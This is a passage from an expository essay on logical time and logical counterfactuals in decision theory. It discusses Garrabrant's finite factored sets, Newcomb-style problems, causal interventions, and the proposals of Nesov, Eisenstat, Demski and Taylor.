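|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | {X} | {Y} | {X, Y} | X and Y strictly before V |
| X and V | {X} | {X, V} | {V} | X and V strictly before Y |
| Y and V | {Y, V} | {Y} | {V} | Y and V strictly before X |
| The whole world, W | {W} | {W} | {W} | All at the same time |

The order therefore depends entirely on the factorization. A set of 8 worlds has 1,681 factorizations, and a set of 16 has more than 180 billion.

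The definitions deal with both difficulties in *Saving Time*. If we can work out an abstract fact from a detailed one, any factors that settle the detailed fact also settle the abstract one. The abstract fact's history therefore contains nothing extra, so it never comes later than the detailed fact. Copies have the same history because two variables with the same content are the same partition. Garrabrant calls this view "variable non-realism", meaning that a variable is just the information it carries.

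However, he gets less than his examples needed. An abstract fact is never later than the detailed one, but it isn't always earlier. For example, if the factors are X and V, then Y and the complete description of the world both have the history {X, V}, although Y contains much less information.

Variable non-realism also gives an odd result in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. In every possible world, either the agent takes one box and the second box is full, or it takes both and the second box is empty. "The agent takes one box" and "the second box is full" divide the worlds in the same way, so they are one variable with one time. Garrabrant accepts this in the interview, where he describes a single fact, at one point in logical time, that goes into both the filling of the boxes and the choice. The agent's choice is then neither later nor earlier than the contents of the box.

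### Finding the order from probabilities

With an imperfect predictor, the framework can rank the two. Garrabrant's main theorem is that two partitions are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of one another. The theorem also covers independence given a third partition. We can therefore observe which variables are independent, assume that their independence is not a coincidence, and ask which orders are compatible with it.

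His first example uses the two bits. Suppose that X is independent of V and that V is not constant. Then X is strictly before Y. The proof has to cover every factored set that could lie behind the data, including those with factors that nobody observes:

1. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in h(X) is in h(Y) or h(V).
2. X and V are orthogonal, so no factor in h(X) is in h(V). All of h(X) is therefore in h(Y).
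3. X and Y together determine V, so by the same reasoning all of h(V) is in h(Y).
4. V is not constant, so h(V) contains at least one factor. That factor is in h(Y) but not in h(X).

Pearl's method cannot find this order from X and Y alone, because it detects only that they are correlated. Adding V does not help, because his standard inference method does not work well with variables that determine one another.

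In Newcomb's problem, let X be the agent's choice and Y the prediction, so that V indicates whether the prediction is wrong. Suppose that 60% of agents take one box, and that the predictor is wrong about 10% of those who take one box and 10% of those who take both.

| | Predicts one box | Predicts both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 54% | 6% |
| Agent takes both boxes | 4% | 36% |

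The predictor's errors are independent of the choice, but not of the prediction. About 7% of predictions of one-boxing are wrong, compared with about 14% of predictions of two-boxing. The choice is therefore strictly before the prediction, as one-boxers wanted, even though the predictor acts first by the clock.

This argument depends on a detail that could easily be different, though. If the predictor were instead wrong 10% of the time whichever prediction it made, and its predictions were not evenly split, the same argument would put the prediction before the choice. It seems implausible that an agent should take one box in the first case and both in the second, when the predictor could be equally accurate in each.

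If exactly half of the agents take one box, errors are independent of both the choice and the prediction. The argument then puts the choice and the prediction each strictly before the other, which is impossible, so no factored set fits the data. Garrabrant's framework, like Pearl's, treats such cases as coincidences that a typical distribution would not contain.

These coincidences are likely to be common among logical facts. The output of a fixed program has only one possible value, so a factored set of logical facts needs probabilities from a reasoner who does not yet know the answers. Garrabrant had hoped to get them from a logical inductor. But suppose an inductor has no useful information about whether the outputs of two slow programs are odd, and gives each a probability of 1/2 of being odd, independently of the other. Then whether the two parities match is independent of each parity,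 just as errors were independent of both the choice and the prediction in the impossible case above. Garrabrant expects a logical inductor to produce roughly this pattern many times. He considers factored sets much closer than Pearl's graphs to showing what depends on what among logical facts, but still far from ready. In the interview he sketches a possible repair that would add rules about which factors or values one may swap, but he had not worked it out.

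*Factored space models* (2024) extends the framework with a test of independence that works between levels of abstraction and allows some variables to determine others. It speculates that this may help with systems that refer to themselves.

### Whether this order is a kind of time

A commenter questioned whether Garrabrant's "before" deserves the name. Imagine ten envelopes with a number in each, and three ways in which two people might learn the numbers:

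- Alice looks in three envelopes, and Bob looks in all ten.
- Alice looks in three envelopes and tells Bob what she saw, and Bob looks in the other seven.
- Bob looks in all ten envelopes and tells Alice the numbers in three of them.

If the factors are the numbers in the envelopes, the history of Alice's knowledge has three factors and the history of Bob's has ten, including her three. Alice's knowledge is therefore strictly before Bob's in every case. But when Bob tells Alice the numbers, he learns them first, his knowledge causes hers, and her knowledge can be computed from his but not the reverse. So "before" does not match the order of time, causation, or computation. The commenter thought it meant something like "depends on fewer basic facts".

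The mismatch between "before" and causation is stranger when Alice forgets something. Suppose she tells Bob about her three envelopes but also looks in a special envelope and keeps that number to herself. Her knowledge is then not before Bob's, because its history includes a factor that his lacks. If she later forgets the special number, her knowledge becomes before his, although what she told him hasn't changed. If "before" meant causation, forgetting the number would have made her knowledge a cause of Bob's.

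Garrabrant partly agreed, and said that this was one reason he spoke of time and not causality. He held that there is nothing more to Alice's knowledge than its information, and that her knowledge after forgetting is simply a new variable, with its own place in the order. When the commenter asked what a scientist could conclude from learning that X is before Y, he offered several answers:

- Someone reasoning about the situation is more likely to know X without knowing Y than the reverse.
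- If X and Y both appear in a causal graph that fits the data without coincidences, and in which no variable determines another, a path leads from X to Y.
- Anything orthogonal to Y, and so useless for learning about Y, is useless for learning about X as well.

He admitted that none of these fully explains why the relation should be called time, and that the lack of a great answer was not a good sign. He still thought the name fitted in some ways. An agent that learns gathers information as it goes, so "later" naturally means "more information". If somebody computes X and Z separately and then computes Y from both, the definition puts X before Y, as one would expect.

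The commenter also asked about worlds whose laws run equally well in both directions. The final state of such a world determines the initial state, so it seems to provide equally good factors, which would give a reversed order. Garrabrant conceded that a large computation has very many factorizations, each with its own "before", but argued that probabilities can single one out. He gave the example of a world with two cells, X and Y, where each step leaves X alone and replaces Y with X XOR Y. If the cells start out independent, with probabilities that are not special, they become dependent after one step, so the starting state stands out. If both probabilities are 1/2, the cells stay independent at every step, and the starting state does not stand out.

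These replies make the order defensible as an account of information, but they are less useful to an agent that wants to know what its choice would change. In the third envelope case, Alice's knowledge comes from Bob's, but an agent in Bob's position that held fixed everything "before" its own state would hold fixed the message it was about to send.

### Time as growing information about a computation

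Vladimir Nesov gave a different account, in which later also means more informed. He was sceptical at first, and suspected that talk of time in decision theory reflects only the order in which somebody happens to solve a problem. That order often runs against physical time, and it need not correspond to anything in the problem itself. If logical time meant anything, he thought, it was probably the process of gradually learning in more detail what a computation does. In May 2022 he added that he now took the idea more seriously, and that perhaps agents should respect logical time in their reasoning.

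He had in mind Scott domains, mathematical spaces that computer scientists use to describe the meaning of programs. If a program prints the digits of a number one at a time, an observer might see nothing, then 3, then 31, then 314. Each is a partial observation, and one observation comes later than another if it contains everything in the other and more. The observations 31 and 32 are not ordered, since neither extends the other.

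Nesov wanted agents to reason only with statements that stay true as they observe more. For a program that prints digits, "the second digit is 1" stays true whatever is printed later, but "the program has printed fewer than three digits" becomes false at the third digit. In his view, an agent's decisions also move it forward in logical time, so if it uses only statements that stay true as it moves forward, what it already knows remains valid after it decides.

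This picture distinguishes weaker facts from earlier ones, which Garrabrant's discussion of abstract facts does not. "The second digit is odd" is a weaker statement than "the second digit is 1", but the observer above learns both at the same moment, when the program prints the digit. For Nesov, logical time is earlier when less of the computation has been observed, and knowing only a weaker statement about it is a different state of knowledge. So an abstract model of an agent's action would need some reason to be available early besides leaving out detail.

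The two FairBots show what such a reason might be. Running the programs cannot settle a case of mutual simulation, because the observer starts with no information about either output and each program waits for the other's. The proof that two FairBots cooperate provides this information without needing either output first. To cover that case, Nesov's order would have to count proofs as observations, which again raises the question of which proofs an agent may use before it decides. He hoped that reasoning from a single point in the order, the logical moment of decision, and using nothing later might rule out spurious proofs like the one in the five-and-ten problem. When a reader asked how his approach compared with finite factored sets, Nesov replied that he had no results yet, only a sense of direction and a lot of theory to study.

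## What an ordering lacks as a theory of intervention

An agent with a perfect ordering of logical facts would know which facts to hold fixed when it supposes a different output, but it would still have to work out what the later facts would be. In physical cases, it can work this out from a causal model, which contains information that an ordering does not.

### The parts of a causal model

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains interventions with a gas grill. Three equations describe it:

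- gas level = gas connected × gas knob
- flame = gas level × igniter
- meat cooked = flame × meat on

The knob, the gas level, the flame and the cooking each run from 0 to 3. The other variables are 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each equation has the effect on the left and its causes on the right, and one can list the variables so that every effect comes after its causes. If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, someone presses the igniter and the meat is on, then the gas level and the flame are both 3 and the meat comes out well done.

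To set the flame to 1 by intervention, one replaces the second equation with "flame = 1". The meat is then rare. The gas level stays at 3 because its equation doesn't include the flame. Someone could do this to a real grill by pouring in kerosene and lighting it with a match.

An intervention needs variables, an order in which to work out their values, and a rule for each variable that gives its value from its causes. We must also be able to replace one rule without changing the others.

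The arrows of a causal graph come from these rules. One variable is a direct cause of another if intervening on it would change the other for some setting of everything else. By convention, modellers leave out of each equation any variable that makes no difference, such as meat cooked in the term "0 × meat cooked" in the equation for the gas level. Under that convention, the earlier program that returned b = 0 · a doesn't depend on a, even though it calls f(3). But a modeller can apply the convention only once the rule is written down.

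### One order with two counterfactuals

Take three programs. The program x returns 1, y calls x and returns the same number, and z calls both of them. Here are two ways to write z:

| | z takes the smaller number | z takes the larger number |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for x | 1 | 1 |
| Rule for y | x | x |
| Rule for z | min(x, y) | max(x, y) |
| Actual outputs | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Value of z if y were 0 | 0 | 1 |

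Both columns have the same order, arrows and actual outputs. Someone who knew only these would know that z might change if y changed, but not whether it would.

Adding probabilities to an ordering doesn't make it a theory of intervention. *Causal graphs and counterfactuals* points out that different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities in a graph with one arrow between two yes-or-no variables. In Newcomb's problem, for example, suppose two predictors can both work out what the agent will do. A contrary predictor reports the truth three-quarters of the time and the opposite otherwise. A guessing predictor reports the truth half the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin. Both are right 75% of the time, whatever the agent does.

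Now suppose the agent took both boxes and the predictor foresaw it. The contrary predictor must have been in a truthful mood, so if the agent had taken one box instead, it would certainly have foreseen that too. The guessing predictor was reporting the truth with probability only 2/3. With probability 1/3, its coin had landed on "both boxes", and the second box would have been empty even if the agent had taken one box.

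Pearl's solution, given in a reply to the post, makes every observed variable a fixed function of its causes and puts all the uncertainty into separate background variables. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) calls models of this kind functional causal models and distinguishes them from causal Bayesian networks, which specify only the probability of each variable given its causes.

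### Where the rules for logical facts would come from

When one program calls another, the code seems to supply the rules. To find out what z would return if y were 0, one can replace the call to y with 0 and run the rest. This also works when the world U() calls the agent A(), but not for Nesov's separate predictor P(), which contains no call to A() to replace. Somebody has to supply a rule that gives P()'s output for each output of A(), including the outputs A() never produces. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognise its own algorithm in an opponent if a programmer had written the opponent in another language or deliberately obscured its code.

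*Sketch Validity Criterion for Logical Counterfactuals* argues that logical facts don't allow local changes. If 2 + 2 were 5, almost every other sum would change too, because one can rewrite almost any sum to contain 2 + 2. Keeping the result consistent would require different axioms.

This assumes that the laws of algebra stay in force. A particular program may be much less disturbed. Suppose a program adds by counting up the second number, using the rules

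n + 0 = n and n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1.

Suppose a program adds by counting up the second number, and we replace its result for 2 + 2 with 5. It finds 2 + 3 by adding 1 to 2 + 2, so it now returns 6. It finds 3 + 2 by starting from 3 + 0 and never uses 2 + 2, so it still returns 5. A program that counts up the first number instead computes the same sums, but after the same replacement it returns 6 for 3 + 2 and 5 for 2 + 3.

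So one can either keep the laws, in which case the change spreads almost everywhere, or keep one program's steps, in which case the counterfactual depends on how somebody wrote the program. An experimenter can settle such questions about a grill by setting the flame and checking the meat, but nobody can set 2 + 2 to 5 and observe what changes.

A commenter on *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds* suggested taking the graph from a theorem prover. Each true sentence would get arrows from the sentences the prover used in its first proof, and a supposition could change only the sentences downstream of it. The commenter saw that false sentences would have no place in this graph. If the prover started from a false supposition to find places for them, it would eventually derive a contradiction, and from that every other sentence. A proof shows which facts a theorem was derived from, but not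 what would be true instead if those facts were different.

The theorem in that post doesn't help find the rules either. It shows that any set of counterfactuals without the troublesome cycles fits some graph without loops. But the proof builds that graph from the finished counterfactuals, with one node for each imagined world, and an agent that already had those counterfactuals would not need the graph.

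### Putting the decision first

Sam Eisenstat made the point about missing rules in the discussion of Gallagher's *A new proposal for logical counterfactuals*, which presents the proof-length clock. He considered a causal network over logical statements a natural candidate for a theory of logical counterfactuals. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen asked what would happen to the network as the agent learned new facts. Eisenstat answered that the agent would condition on them, as in any Bayesian network. He added that each node has "a full table of counterfactuals", which is more than an ordering provides.

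A node's table lists the value the node would take for every combination of its parents' values. A node with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 rows. If the parents are logical facts, 1,023 of those rows describe mathematically impossible combinations.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory can be read as proposing a network of this kind. It calls for a graph with nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations, and for surgery on the node that represents the agent's own decision. But Eisenstat considered the account informal, and said he knew of no proposal that both defined a network and worked on some easy examples. He then corrected himself, because the decision-first order described earlier does define a network, with an arrow from each fact to every later one.

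One way to fill in the tables is to take a probability distribution P that is still uncertain about logical facts. Let d be the decision and φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ the other facts. The table for each fact gives its probability conditional on d and all the facts before it. An intervention on the decision would normally cut the arrows leading into it, but here there are none to cut. The probability of the other facts after the intervention is therefore

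P(φ₁ | d) × P(φ₂ | d, φ₁) × … × P(φₙ | d, φ₁, …, φₙ₋₁) = P(φ₁, …, φₙ | d).

The right-hand side is the probability of those facts given the decision. Setting the decision has the same effect as learning it, and the order of the other facts does not affect the result.

This is why the network does as well as proof-based agents wherever those agents work. On Eisenstat's account, a proof-based agent recommends an action when every reasonable distribution over logical facts would lead to the same recommendation, and otherwise recommends nothing. The network also has a problem with conditioning that Soares and Fallenstein raise. If P gives an action probability 0, the probabilities conditional on that action are undefined.

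The calculation also shows why the network fails on *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Any distribution that respects PA's theorems must give the payoff of 0 once it conditions on action 1. Compare this with the order most people have in mind:

| Order of the facts | If the agent takes action 1 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| PA's consistency, proof search, action, payoff | PA is still consistent and the search still fails | 10 |
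| Action, then everything else | PA is inconsistent and the search succeeds | 0 |

The good row was easy to write because someone who understood the story picked four variables and took the rules for the action and the payoff from the code. A general method would have to do this without the story. Eisenstat didn't think the goal was misguided. He believed that people use networks of this kind, and choose a strategy in advance, in every thought experiment where they have an intuition about what to do.

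### A test against the axioms for causal counterfactuals

While the proof-length conjecture still looked plausible, Eisenstat and others had tried to interpret it in terms of causal networks, which he said "didn't quite work". He cited a blog post from August 2015 that tests a simpler idea, that y is a counterfactual consequence of x whenever PA proves x → y. The test uses three axioms that David Galles and Judea Pearl proposed in 1998 for causal counterfactuals:

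- **Effectiveness:** if one sets X to x, then X is x.
- **Composition:** if setting X to x would make W equal to w, then setting W to w as well makes no further difference.
- **Reversibility:** suppose that setting X to x and W to w would make Y equal to y, and that setting X to x and Y to y would make W equal to w. Then setting X to x alone makes Y equal to y.

Provable implication satisfies effectiveness, since PA proves x → x. It also satisfies composition. If PA proves x → w, then PA proves "x and w together imply y" exactly when it proves x → y.

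An ordering can violate reversibility, the axiom that if x and w imply y, and x and y imply w, then x implies y. For example, let x be 0 = 0, and let w and y both be the statement that PA is consistent. Both premises hold trivially, but PA does not prove x → y, because it does not prove its own consistency. When both premises hold, the conclusion holds if and only if PA proves that x implies "y or w".

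A reader doubted that this was a defect. Two facts that depend on each other might have more than one stable state, as in some loops of mutual prediction. Galles and Pearl exclude such cases by assuming the equations always have a single solution. The blog post's author agreed that logic might need to allow them.

More seriously, all three axioms hold for the unwanted conditionals that PA proves in the 2015 counterexample, so checking them does not reveal what went wrong there. The axioms also apply to causal systems with loops, so they can't require influence to run in only one direction.

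### Whether the order belongs to mathematics or to the agent

Suppose somebody did produce an order with rules attached. Eisenstat saw a dilemma about what kind of thing it would be.

If the order is objective, even his two unrelated multiplications must come in some order, which he found absurd. He objected partly because nobody could find out which comes first, but also because he thought the available tools had "the wrong shape" for the job. They tend to treat easy facts as early ones, but it is simple to generate statements that are hard to evaluate and have nothing to do with the agent, which is all his digit-of-π style of counterexample relied on.

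Satanove wanted an order that follows how an agent learns theorems. Such an order removes the absurdity, since an agent may well work out one product before the other. But sometimes an agent has to suppose that something it already knows is false, and an order of learning puts that fact among the past facts that the agent should hold fixed.

Transparent Newcomb is the standard example. Both boxes are see-through. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it concludes that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. Otherwise it leaves the box empty.

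An agent that sees the million in the box and holds everything it knows fixed will take both boxes, because that pays $1,000 more. But a reliable predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so an agent that reasons this way gets only $1,000. Only agents that would turn down the extra $1,000 while looking at the full box get the million. To justify this choice by a counterfactual, such an agent must think "if I took both, the box would be empty" while it can see that the box is full.

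The difference between the two predictors with 75% accuracy also matters here. An agent that chooses its policy before looking needs to know only the accuracy, but an agent that has seen the full box needs to know the rule the predictor follows to work out what would have been in the box otherwise.

### A mugging that depends on a digit of π

In the counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. A policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 before the toss, but once the coin has landed tails, paying just costs the agent $100.

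The logical coin version replaces the toss with a mathematical fact, such as whether some very distant digit of π is even. Suppose the agent gets the $10,000 if the digit is even, but has calculated the digit and found it odd. An ordinary coin could have landed heads, but this digit could never have been even, although the agent could not have known that before calculating it.

The two thought experiments require different things from an order. In transparent Newcomb, the fact the agent already knows, that the box is full, should change with the choice. In the mugging, the agent has to give weight to a case it knows to be impossible, while the digit of π should stay fixed because paying has no influence on it. Moving the digit elsewhere in the order won't achieve that, so an objective order doesn't solve the problem either.

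Benson-Tilsen pointed out that an agent using Eisenstat's network would be dynamically inconsistent here. Before calculating the digit, it would want to bind itself to pay, but afterwards it would refuse. Eisenstat agreed, and withdrew his suggestion that adding a choice of strategy on top of the network could fix this.

He mentioned another option, in which the agent picks a strategy using one fixed probability distribution and treats everything it later learns, including mathematical facts, as an observation. If the distribution is coherent, meaning that it respects all logical consequences, it already assigns probability 1 to the true digit, so the agent refuses to pay. No program could compute such a distribution anyway. Demski had worked on distributions that don't initially assign probability 1 to every logical truth, but Benson-Tilsen thought basic questions about them were still open.

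Eisenstat looked for a loophole, such as saying the agent made a mistake by letting itself learn certain facts, but found none that worked in other thought experiments. He concluded that an agent should suppose such facts false even though it knows they are true. But then the order depends on more than the agent's beliefs, so calling it "epistemic" is odd. He thought further progress would require a richer idea of what an agent is. He also admitted that his split between objective and subjective was crude, and expected the answer to look like neither.

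Abram Demski would not count these cases against an account of counterfactuals. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* he lists transparent Newcomb and the counterfactual mugging under "logical updatelessness", the problem of choosing as if one had not yet learned certain logical facts. He places ordinary Newcomb, the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge under counterfactuals proper. This division is reasonable and makes an order of learning more defensible, but it leaves the difficult cases to a theory of logical updatelessness, which nobody has, as the trouble over when to select a policy showed.

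### Demski's proposal that the two expectations should agree

A conditional can differ from a counterfactual. If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, somebody else did, but it doesn't follow that if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, somebody else would have. Demski argues that when an agent considers its own actions, conditionals and counterfactuals should still give the same expected payoff. Otherwise a bookmaker could sell the agent a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

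Newcomb's problem can illustrate how such a scheme might work. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely to take one box or both, and so gives the second box a 50% chance of being full. The predictor is perfect. Given that the agent takes both boxes it expects $1,000, but a causal calculation puts the value of taking both at $501,000. A bookmaker then proceeds as follows:

1. Before the choice, the bookmaker pays $1,001 for the agent's winnings from taking both boxes, with the deal off if it takes one. The agent agrees, because it expects those winnings to be $1,000.
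2. The bookmaker also bets $1 at even odds that the agent will take one box. The agent considers this fair.
3. When the agent is choosing, the bookmaker offers to sell the same winnings back for $500,000, again only if it takes both. By the causal calculation they are worth $501,000, so the agent agrees.

If the agent takes both boxes, it loses $498,999 on the two deals and wins $1 on the side bet. If it takes one, it loses $1. A defender of causal decision theory could reply that an agent who foresaw the whole scheme would turn down the first deal. Demski finds the argument fairly damning and reports that Eisenstat, who had favoured much freer counterfactuals, came to accept it.

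The dispute between networks and conditioning is older. A participant in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* recalls that Wei Dai preferred an approach based on conditioning, and that this was one reason Dai declined to co-author a paper that emphasised causal graphs.

Demski doesn't want agents to calculate counterfactuals from conditionals, though, because agents that do so fail at Troll Bridge. He wants the two to be separate quantities that agree in real situations. Suppose an agent's counterfactual value for crossing the bridge is 10, and suppose, for the sake of the Löbian argument, that it has proved that crossing leads to the explosion. Its conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but its counterfactual value can stay at 10, so it crosses anyway, and for a good reason. The step from "there is a proof that crossing is bad" to "crossing is bad" therefore fails, and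 Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Since the agent never finds a proof that crossing is bad, its conditional expectation stays at 10 and agrees with its counterfactual value.

This approach needs no ordering of logical facts. Demski compares it to probability theory, whose founders had to set aside the question of which beliefs are correct and look for rules that any rational beliefs must follow. The one rule he is confident about is that if B is true, and A would be true if B were true, then A is true. An agent can therefore test a counterfactual about an action by taking that action.

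That rule alone is too weak to make the two expectations agree. In one of Demski's examples, the small box holds $1, the large box holds $10 or nothing, and the agent plays repeatedly. Under a "physical" hypothesis, taking both boxes always adds $1. Under a "logical" hypothesis, taking one box pays $10 and taking both pays $1. Suppose the agent takes one box and gets $10, as both hypotheses predict once the choice is known. An agent that mostly believes the physical hypothesis now concludes that it would have got $11 by taking both. Since it didn't take both, no payoff contradicts this, and anyone who bet that taking both would have paid $1 probably loses the stake.

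One repair would be to refund all bets about actions the agent doesn't take. The usual way of constructing refundable bets makes them respond to proofs, which brings back the Troll Bridge problem. Demski would need a new kind of conditional bet, and he says he has not yet constructed a solution.

### Taylor's two alternatives

Jessica Taylor rejects the question that logical time was meant to answer. She imagines a robot that learns its source code, takes action X, and later runs the code and sees that it returns X. If the robot still believes it could have taken Y, it seems committed to a world in which the same code returns Y. No such world is consistent, so reasoning about it far enough leads to a contradiction. Taylor takes this as a reason to think no one will ever find a satisfactory theory of such worlds.

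Her first alternative, counterfactual nonrealism, denies that there is any fact about what would have happened. While the robot is deciding, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can use ordinary "if … then" statements about each action. Afterwards, the statements about Y are vacuously true because Y didn't happen, and the robot no longer needs them. One problem is that an observer who can already predict the robot can't easily judge whether it chose well, because for that observer the statements about Y were vacuous from the start. Another is spurious proofs. This view probably needs the chicken rule to block them, and Taylor accepted that the rule runs into problems in Troll Bridge.

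The other alternative is that if the robot had taken Y, its source code would have been different. A different program can return Y without contradiction. A spurious proof would begin by showing that the robot's actual code returns X, which is irrelevant to a world where the robot has other code. But this supposition also requires a different past, in which the programmers wrote something else and some earlier event must have led them to do so.

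This is the opposite of an intervention, which changes the action and leaves its causes alone. Demski objected that the imagined worlds could differ from the real one in ways that mislead the agent. Suppose the agent has faced the five-and-ten problem many times, and going left has always paid 10. To evaluate going right, it must imagine a world in which a program with the same experience goes right. Such programs might exist mostly in worlds where going right pays 100, so the agent would go right and get 5.

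Taylor replied that the logical counterfactual is even stranger. It requires the agent to imagine that a program which maximises its payoff takes the worse option, when the natural conclusion would be that the program isn't maximising that payoff. After this exchange, Demski found Taylor's alternative, policy-dependent source code, more plausible but still expected it to fail on his example. Taylor later wrote that it works less well than she had thought when she proposed it.
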